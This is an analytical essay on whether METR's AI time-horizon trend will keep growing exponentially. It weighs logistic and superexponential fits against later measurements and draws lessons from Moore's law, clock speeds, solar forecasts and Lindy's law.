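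The hyperbola has the opposite problem, since one drawn through both points would become infinite less than a day after o3's release. The time left before a hyperbola becomes infinite shrinks by the same factor as the horizon grows, and the horizon grew about 2,800-fold in a little over six years.

Kwa and colleagues discussed but did not fit two more flexible curves: a logistic curve and a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. They thought extra parameters would probably lead to overfitting, because they had only 11 systems and two parameters already fit the data closely. Because a logistic curve starts out almost exponential, they also considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau" without any sign of levelling off. METR makes the same point on its tracker page, adding that small differences in the data can produce very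 different ceilings.

Ge and colleagues, however, say that METR fitted logistic curves and found an inflection point far in the future. The appendix they cite contains no such estimate, only the argument that nobody could make a reliable one.

### A logistic curve through 15 systems

Ge and colleagues used the 15 systems that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. All the horizons came from METR's original 170 tasks. Their curve is

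$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. They chose the three parameters that gave the smallest average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons. The best curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

They also fitted a more complex model, which multiplies a system's base ability by a factor for reasoning. The table shows each curve's average squared error. The last column is the square root of that figure, which gives the typical error in minutes.

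| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve appears to fit much better than the exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because they and METR fitted their curves in different ways. The curves are also compared only on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

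### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The unequal weighting is large enough to change the conclusion. A 10% error is about 14 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 138 minutes, but only half a minute for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes. When the errors are squared, GPT-5's counts about 650 times as much. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% error counts the same for every system.

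Refitting both curves to the horizons METR published for the 15 systems gives average squared errors of about 28 and 333, close to the paper's figures.

| AI system | METR's measurement | Logistic curve | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 0.001 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | about 20 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 65 minutes | 52 minutes |
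| o3 | 94 minutes | 84 minutes | 62 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 130 minutes | 92 minutes |

The four newest systems account for about 96% of the exponential's squared error. The logistic curve fits these systems closely, but its value for GPT-2 is about ten thousand times too small. This adds almost nothing to the logistic's squared error, because the miss is only two seconds and errors are measured in minutes before being squared.

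The exponential was also at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to logarithms, while Ge and colleagues measured its error in minutes. An exponential fitted to the minutes has an average squared error of roughly 95, which removes most of the gap between 27 and 340, though the logistic curve's error is still lower. If both curves are fitted to logarithms instead, the logistic curve has no ceiling, because the four newest systems lie above the exponential's straight line and any downward bend makes the fit worse.

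The better scale depends on the measurement errors. METR's errors are closer to a constant percentage than to a constant number of minutes, which favors fitting logarithms over minimizing squared errors in minutes. For recent systems the errors can reach a factor of two, so a curve that typically misses by five minutes follows the newest measurements far more closely than their accuracy justifies. A forecaster who thinks the oldest systems are irrelevant can openly leave them out and fit the logarithms of the rest.

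### Base ability times reasoning

The argument for the more complex model is better because it gives a reason for growth to slow. Ge and colleagues suggest that AI systems first improved through more data and larger models, until this became too expensive. Reasoning models then drove progress from late 2024. New technologies often improve fastest soon after they are introduced, so the rapid progress since then may not last.

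In the model, the horizon is

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability, and $r$ counts only for systems trained to reason. When both are logistic, the best fit puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

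When abilities multiply, several technologies that each level off can together look like one long exponential. Suppose two technologies each double a system's horizon every 14 months. Together they double it every seven months. When one levels off, the doubling time rises to 14 months, and when the other does too, growth stops. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They conclude that METR's straight line amounts to assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, and they leave others to judge whether that is likely.

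This is a reasonable description of what the exponential assumes, but the estimated inflection date of June 2026 is very uncertain, because at most seven of the 15 systems were reasoning models and all of them came out before that date.

### What METR measured next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection on 6 June 2025 puts the ceiling at twice that day's horizon. Ge and colleagues don't report either number, but METR's data allow fairly close estimates of both. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks before that date and GPT-5 nine weeks after it. A straight line between their horizons gives 114 minutes on 6 June and a ceiling of 3.8 hours. The refitted curve, which uses all 15 systems, gives 105 minutes and a ceiling of 3.5 hours.

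A longer horizon was already public by the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last system in the fit, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the same 170 tasks. METR added that result to its data on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. It added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, eleven days after the paper's date, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, in May 2026.

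The next table compares these results with the two refitted curves.

| AI system | Logistic curve | Exponential since 2019 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 2.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), March 2026 | 3.2 hours | 3.4 hours | at least 16 hours |

Both curves were far too low. METR's original exponential, fitted to all the years since 2019, stayed below the logistic until early 2026, so results from the first months after the supposed inflection point could not have favoured it. The model with separate base and reasoning abilities was also too low, since its forecast was close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when that exponential reaches only about five hours.

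The faster exponentials did better. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's newer set of 228 tasks. Four more months of growth would bring that to about 10 hours at the 131-day doubling time METR found for systems since 2023, or about 14 hours at the 89-day doubling time it found for systems since 2024. The results are strong evidence against a ceiling of about four hours and an inflection point in June 2025. They are also evidence against a seven-month doubling time, but they don't rule out growth levelling off later at a higher ceiling.

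Ge and colleagues' work later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). The new title is a statement instead of a question. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and says the aim is to expose fragile forecasts, but it now also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The argument about fragility holds even though the predicted ceiling failed, because the same 15 measurements give a ceiling of 3.5 hours or no ceiling at all, depending on how the forecaster weights the errors. The title's claim is much harder to defend with this curve.

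### How much the later measurements can settle

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is weaker evidence against the 3.5-hour ceiling than it appears, because METR measured it on the newer tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rose by the same percentage, it would be between five and six hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the lowest of METR's alternative analyses gives 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 alone therefore does not quite exclude the rescaled ceiling. Mythos Preview makes that ceiling much less plausible, although METR tested both systems on largely the same tasks, so the two estimates probably share some errors.

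The upper end of the range is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR few failures from which to set an upper limit. Lee quotes a post in which David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate is. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Ruling out a ceiling of four hours takes only a reliable lower limit, which a system can establish by solving longer tasks. Detecting a ceiling of 40 hours would take many tasks around and above that length, but METR's longest task was 30 hours. The old task set therefore could not have distinguished horizons levelling off at 40 hours in the summer of 2026 from continued growth.

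METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. The clearest gains are on tasks where a program can check the answer. AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one such task, they designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

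Time horizons can therefore keep growing on METR's original kind of task while practical usefulness grows more slowly. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this has happened. Using OpenAI's data on its own research work, he reports that the 80% time horizon on that work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and slower growth does not imply a ceiling. But they are a reason not to read METR's trend as a forecast for ordinary work.

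Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a difference in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the system works. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but their scores improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set, with no plateau on the messier half. But a program scored all of those tasks, so this result does not show how fast progress is on work that only people can judge.

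### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss published a broader comparison in the same month as Ge and colleagues. He used results on individual tasks rather than the time horizons METR had calculated, and he included the newer task set and systems up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. His model, which comes from educational testing, estimates each AI system's ability, each task's difficulty, and how sharply each task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

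He then tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve adds steady acceleration, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. The table shows when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work. Moss mentions 125 years as a possible threshold for AI that can automate coding in the AI Futures Project's model.

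| Growth of ability | One month: average date (95% range) | 125 years: average date (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
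| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The four shapes fitted about equally well. Moss compared them with a score that measures how well a model predicts each result from the others, and the scores differed by at most about six points. Their predicted probabilities of success were also almost equally accurate. Yet the linear and quadratic curves differ by an average of ten months in when they reach a value of one month, and by more than two and a half years in when they reach 125 years. The saturating curve almost never reaches either value.

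The four shapes score almost the same partly because of how they were tested. The model allows each system's ability to differ from the trend, so it can predict a missing result from the same system's other results, and the shape of the trend hardly matters. A more direct test would leave out the newest systems entirely and forecast their abilities, but with so few systems, that might not distinguish the shapes either.

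Thomas Kwa of METR commented that there were measurements going back to 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older systems, but the curves' scores differed by at most about three points, too little to show which fits best. With the older data included, the trend visibly bends around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and none of the four smooth curves follows that bend well. Moss did not try a line with one change of slope.

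Each range in the table assumes that its shape is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape is correct. Moss says the ranges are too narrow even under that assumption, because he treated the human times as exact. For the linear model, he estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. The 125-year threshold is 1,500 months of work, or 10.6 doublings beyond one month. At 4.3 months each, those doublings take almost four years, so a small change in the doubling time moves the forecast date considerably.

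Moss and METR also disagree about horizons at 80% reliability. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, while Moss calculates 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects the level of the trend much more than its slope. Under the linear model, Moss's stricter definition delays the projected date for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability from February 2029 to October 2030.

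### The case for superexponential growth

Moss's quadratic curve is superexponential, and Kwa and colleagues give one argument that horizons must eventually grow this way. If an AI system could complete every task that human experts can, with at least 50% success, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because none of those tasks would be too long for it. An exponential never becomes infinite, so the trend would have to become superexponential before such a system arrived.

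This follows from the definition of the time horizon, but it doesn't determine when the bend would come. It could be in 2027 or 2060, or possibly never if nobody builds such a system. METR's task set also could not measure an infinite horizon.

A simple model of long tasks makes the argument more concrete. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, and a system fails each step with probability $\varepsilon$. If a single failure ruins the task, the chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the system completes half of the tasks of length

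$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

The horizon is 69 steps at a failure rate of 1%, 138 at 0.5% and 693 at 0.1%. If developers halve the failure rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. If they instead reduce it by 0.2 percentage points every year, starting from 1%, the horizon rises from 69 steps to 86, 115, 173 and 346 over four years, and becomes infinite in the fifth.

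Small improvements in accuracy can therefore produce large gains in task length. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, which found that even diminishing gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth. But the model does not determine how quickly failure rates will fall. Removing the last few errors is often harder than removing the first ones, and a failure rate that settled at 0.1% would cap task length. Real systems can also notice and correct mistakes, which Kwa and colleagues consider one of the main causes of past growth in horizons.

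The argument with the most direct evidence concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected this to become substantial when horizons reached tens of hours. METR investigated it at Anthropic and published a partly redacted report in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems doing research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

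That is evidence that the feedback exists, but a line with one change of slope would also show a single doubling of the rate. Superexponential growth requires the rate to keep rising. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report that matters most for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

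The faster growth since 2024 may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training accounts for a large share of compute spending. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute multiplies it by fifty, even if its total compute stays the same, but it can make that shift only once. Kwa and colleagues considered the same possibility in 2025, though they thought this kind of training was more likely to raise the growth rate than to give a one-time boost.

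The past trend does little to distinguish a temporary boost from continuing acceleration. Moss tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite at some date, and the data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed beforehand. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also account for part of the apparent acceleration. The two explanations do lead to different forecasts. If the boost was temporary, doubling times should lengthen towards their pre-2024 level by the end of 2027. If AI is speeding up AI research, each doubling should take less time than the last, though METR would need enough tasks lasting weeks to measure this.

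## When a close fit does carry information

We cannot tell from METR's past measurements whether the faster growth since 2024 will last, however closely a curve fits them. The forecaster has to look at what produced the trend. A straight line on a logarithmic axis deserves more trust if a known process explains it, if the money and labour behind it can keep growing, if it has continued through several changes of technology, if similar quantities elsewhere have behaved the same way, and if the people involved are working to keep it going. Chips met all these conditions for decades, and some of their trends still stopped.

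### Why transistor counts kept doubling

For most of its history, Moore's law depended on making transistors smaller. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, each new generation of manufacturing in the early decades cut their length and width by about 30%. This roughly halved each transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on the same silicon. The cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year.

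Shrinking transistors also let chips run faster without running hotter, as long as the voltage fell too. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. Reducing the transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30% also multiplies $C$ by 0.7 and allows $f$ to rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49, of its earlier value. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49 of its earlier value, so the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre.

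Each round of shrinking took more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how many researchers the industry's research spending could pay for. They divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of American men with university degrees. The resulting number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, while the density of transistors kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

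The factor of 18 depends on which research counts. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues get a factor of 8 if they include only the semiconductor share of each company's research, judged by its patents, and 26 if they use a broader definition. They also assume that density grew at a constant rate. If growth slowed towards the end, as other evidence suggests, productivity fell faster than they estimate.

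The straight line on Moore's graph depended on rising research effort. Research rose 18-fold over 43 years while density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level and each doubling had still been 14% harder, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to more than seven, and density would have doubled only about ten times by 2014.

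Factories also became more expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises about 19% a year. Companies could therefore afford each new factory only by selling far more transistors than before. They managed this for decades because people found new uses for cheaper chips, but the fitted line didn't guarantee that demand would keep up.

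### Many S-curves in a row

In *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted a series of S-shaped curves to the density of the densest chip each year from Fairchild, and later Intel, between 1959 and 2013. They found six waves of growth. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three or more. They connect the waves with changes in technology, such as a new type of transistor in the 1960s, silicon gates around 1971 and printing with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s.

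Waves like these can combine into a steady trend, as in Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress. If each wave multiplies density by ten and a new one starts every nine years, density doubles about every 33 months on average. Burg and Ausubel get the same doubling time by fitting a plain exponential to data since 1973.

The evidence for exactly six waves is weak. Six curves with three parameters each have 18 parameters in total, fitted to at most 55 yearly values, and the program that located the waves searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches. A criterion related to AIC favours six curves (−46) over two (−40) and over an exponential with one change of rate (−26), but it doesn't fully account for the search. Choosing the technologies after seeing the waves also makes it easier to find a match for each wave.

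Whatever the exact number of waves, a trend that has continued through several technologies has already passed limits that would have stopped any one of them, so it is better evidence than an equally straight line from a single technology. But it does not show that the next technology will be ready in time. Burg and Ausubel drew another S-curve through the midpoints of their six waves and concluded that density might level off after one or two more waves. They call this speculative, which is fair because the curve is based on only six points.

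Similar trends elsewhere also provide some support. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Kryder's law, under which the amount of data on a given area of hard disk doubled roughly every year for decades. The costs of dozens of other products have also fallen exponentially. But people tend to notice the trends that fit. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore recalls that his name became attached to almost anything in the industry that plotted as a straight line on logarithmic paper.

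### A schedule for the whole industry

Chip makers also turned the trend into a plan. A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials, mostly from other companies, which have to invest years in advance. In the 1990s, the industry began to publish joint roadmaps that specified what each generation would need and when, so suppliers could all work towards the same date.

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes how the forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, by Paul van Gerven, quotes an interview in which Moore similarly said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". If companies treat the forecast as a target, they will increase their research whenever they fall behind it. The trend line then stays straight even as progress takes more effort, and the growing difficulty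 is visible in research budgets long before the line bends.

Companies sometimes beat the schedule. The 1999 roadmap planned for features of 130 nanometres in 2002 and 100 nanometres in 2005. According to Semiconductor Digest, the industry reached 130 nanometres a year early, and the 2001 edition moved the 100-nanometre target up to 2003. But companies missed the schedule for clock speed in the same roadmaps. The table gives the planned speeds in gigahertz, from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) and a presentation by Kahng (2002).

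| Year | 1999 roadmap | 2001 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 |

The later edition planned for faster growth a few years before growth ended. Intel's 3.8-gigahertz processor of 2004 was within 5% of the 2001 roadmap's figure for that year, so a forecaster who checked the trend then would have found it almost exactly on schedule. The roadmap called for 6.7 gigahertz in 2007, but by then clock speeds had stopped rising. Planning can coordinate companies, but it could not remove the physical limit they ran into.

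### What slowed, and who saw it coming

The limit was heat. Transistors leaked too much current at low voltages, so voltage could not keep falling. If designers keep raising the clock speed at constant voltage, a 30% shrink leaves the power per transistor at 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, but halves its area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of both Dennard scaling and rising clock speeds to 2007, while a commenter dates the problems to 2005. Transistors kept shrinking because chip makers redesigned them with new insulating materials such as hafnium oxide. The Shape of Code dates the next slowdown, in the shrinking itself, to around 2014, but Burg and Ausubel find that it began around 2000. Their data run only to 2013 because Intel stopped publishing the figures the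 following year.

The date when cost per transistor stopped falling steeply is even less certain because manufacturers rarely disclose their costs, but analysts commonly put it in the early 2010s. The number of transistors in a processor has continued to grow, helped by larger chips and by packages that combine several chips. Paolo Gargini, a veteran of the roadmaps, reports the industry's assessment that stacking transistors vertically will extend Moore's law from 2025 to at least 2040. The industry's planners missed their earlier target of 6.7 gigahertz but beat their schedule for feature size.

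A straight line fitted to clock speeds up to 2004 gave no sign that they were about to stop rising. Some plots didn't show the stop even after it happened. According to its notes, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* took its points for 2001 to 2016 from the 2002 roadmap. These points were planned speeds, not measurements, so they continued the line.

Engineers who studied the mechanism did better. In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues calculated in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that gains in clock speed would diminish and that signals would take too long to travel along the wires as chips shrank. In their subtitle, they declared "the end of the road" for conventional processor designs. The roadmap writers also knew of obstacles. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on LessWrong, the 1999 edition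 warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Much of the worry was about leakage through the insulation.

The engineers were right about the physics but overestimated how much that wall would stop, since the industry got past it. The roadmaps' clock speeds also stayed far too high until the 2007 edition, although they were described as targets, some of which nobody yet knew how to reach. Forecasters who knew the mechanism could identify which trends were at risk, but they could not reliably predict when those trends would end.

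### Trends that forecasters bent too soon

Expecting a trend to stop can be as serious a mistake as expecting it to continue. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-term scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In early 2016, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), the agency projected that the world would add about 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year. By 2018 its projections started from a higher level, but pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario still had yearly additions declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035.

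In 2024 the world added 593 gigawatts of solar capacity, more than six times the figure projected for 2035. That number comes from a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer about their study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. Even the most ambitious scenario in the 2022 edition has additions peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The three favour a fully renewable energy system and have published much higher solar forecasts, but they also found that the IEA had projected total energy demand fairly accurately and that its large errors were in fast-growing technologies.

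The main scenario assumes that current policies continue, so it is not quite a forecast. Jonathan Koomey argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that it was inconsistent even as a projection of current policies. Existing policies had produced rapid growth in yearly additions, yet the scenario had that growth ending as soon as the projection began, under the same policies. He suspects that the IEA's model arbitrarily limited how much solar power a grid could absorb.

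A forecast of flat annual installations also conflicts with Wright's law. The world had about 500 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2018, and adding 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years would multiply that by five, or 2.3 doublings. According to Koomey, costs fall 20% to 25% per doubling, so panels would become 40% to 50% cheaper while annual sales stayed the same. The forecaster would need to explain why cheaper panels didn't increase sales, for example because of a shortage of land or grid connections.

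The IEA has since changed its outlook. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the 2024 edition projects that solar electricity will quadruple by 2030.

In May 2026, Scott Alexander put the solar scenarios in a "hall of fame" of forecasts that bent a trend too early, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He also included the logistic ceiling on METR's time horizons, which later AI systems exceeded, and the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline in those countries to level off, but it continued. Birth rates cannot fall below zero, so the decline has to flatten eventually, but that limit gives no information about the year in which the flattening starts. Alexander thinks it may have begun in South Korea in 2025.

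Alexander chose these examples to make a point, and they all show one type of mistake. Forecasters have also extended trends too far, as with clock speed, the 1960 population curve and Moore's 57-inch wafer. In both sets of examples, the forecasters had no good reason to expect the trend to bend at a particular date, or not to bend at all.

### Does a trend's age show how long it will last?

Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best guide. For people who don't understand it, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the rapid scaling of AI from 2019, so by this rule it would continue for another seven years. He puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

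The 22% comes from imagining an observer who encounters the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is $T$ years old and will end within $t$ more years, that fraction must be greater than $T/(T+t)$, so

$$P(\text{ends within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+t}$$

If $T$ is 7 and $t$ is 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule in *Nature* in 1993 and applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species.

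Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the argument works only for an observer who doesn't know the trend's age. Once the age is known, it no longer matters that the observer arrived at a random moment, and the forecast depends entirely on how long the observer expected such trends to last beforehand. Gott's formula is correct only if the prior probability of a total lifetime $T$ is proportional to $1/T^2$, a prior with no typical lifetime. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), gives an equivalent assumption, that the risk of ending in a given year is one divided by the age, so the risk halves each time the age doubles.

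Dogs do have a typical lifetime, but Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six over ten years old, he offered Gott two-to-one odds that it would not live that long, with $1,000 at stake on each dog. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. By 2008 all six had died.

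The rule's successes are also less impressive than they look, because its 95% range is extremely wide. For the musical *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, the range was another 100 days to 415 years. For a seven-year-old trend, it is nine weeks to 273 years.

Even if Lindy's law is true, the forecast for how long an AI trend will last depends on the prior. For a seven-year-old trend, Gott's formula gives a median of seven more years and an infinite mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead defines the law as the mean remaining life being equal to the present age, $T$, and shows that lifetimes then follow a steeper distribution. The chance of surviving another $t$ years becomes $(T/(T+t))^2$, so the same trend has about a 40% chance of ending within two years.

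Changing the start date matters just as much. The table uses four dates that a forecaster might choose in 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, median equals age | Chance of ending within two years, mean equals age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| 2017, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
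| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the change of slope in Epoch AI's index | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander writes that the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI's analysis dates that change to April 2024, so by his rule the chance of another change within two years would be about 50% rather than 22%. That change could be a further acceleration rather than the end of rapid progress.

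Another problem is that people didn't pick the trend at random. They began to ask when AI progress would end after it had become impressive. Suppose nobody would have asked during the first five years, and two years have passed since. The observer's random moment can then fall only in those two years and whatever time remains, so the same reasoning gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within two more years. That is more than double the chance calculated without this restriction, although the trend is no older or weaker. This supports Caves's view that the answer comes entirely from the prior and not from the random moment.

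The rule is still useful as a check on forecasters who assume that a trend will bend immediately. By 2018, solar installations had outgrown the IEA's projections every year since 2002. After those 16 years, the rule would have given a 1 in 17 chance that growth would end within a year, whereas the IEA treated that as its main case. But the rule would also have favored continued growth in clock speeds. Kurzweil's chart starts in 1976, so in 2004 the rule would have given only a 7% chance that the rise would end within two years, even though engineers could already explain why it should.

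### AI's inputs

We also know more about AI than its age, so its age should not be the main evidence. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, while the research effort behind chips rose about 7% a year, a rate that a growing industry can sustain for decades. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expected the industry's cumulative compute to rise about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, or more than threefold a year.

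Most of that growth has to come from larger budgets. Suppose the computing power chips deliver per dollar doubles every two years, and a training run costs $100 million today. The table shows what a run would cost later if companies kept increasing compute at a constant rate. Thomas Kwa's 2026 model assumes the lower rate until 2029.

| Yearly growth in compute | Cost after four years | Cost after ten years |
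|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | $1.1 billion | $44 billion |
| 4.1 times | $7 billion | $4 trillion |

Companies could pay for four more years of growth at either rate. After ten years at the higher rate, a single training run would cost a noticeable share of the world economy. The growth must therefore slow within a decade unless chips improve much faster or AI earns far more than it does now. Electricity and chip supply could limit growth sooner, because power plants and chip factories take years to build. OpenAI's spending projections show its compute growing more slowly after about 2028.

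Better algorithms are the other main input, and forecasters know much less about them. Estimates of the yearly gain centre on 3.5-fold but vary widely. Alexander notes that researchers have repeatedly found new ways to generate training data when the supply seemed to be running out, and that nobody knows how long this will last. AI systems could add to the research effort, as new researchers did for chips, but judging by Bloom and colleagues' results, much of any extra effort may be needed just to keep the growth rate steady.

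AI progress has already continued through some changes of technique. Alexander's later post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. METR's series starts in 2019, so it covers only the last two, and growth sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The record for chips is longer, with about fifty years and perhaps six waves of new techniques. The AI record shows that a new technique can arrive before growth stalls, but it is too short to show that one usually does.

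No industry roadmap sets a schedule for time horizons as one did for feature size. But companies plan data centres several years ahead, which makes a sudden stop in compute growth less likely over the next year or two. These plans give little assurance about the early 2030s, since companies can cancel projects they have not started.

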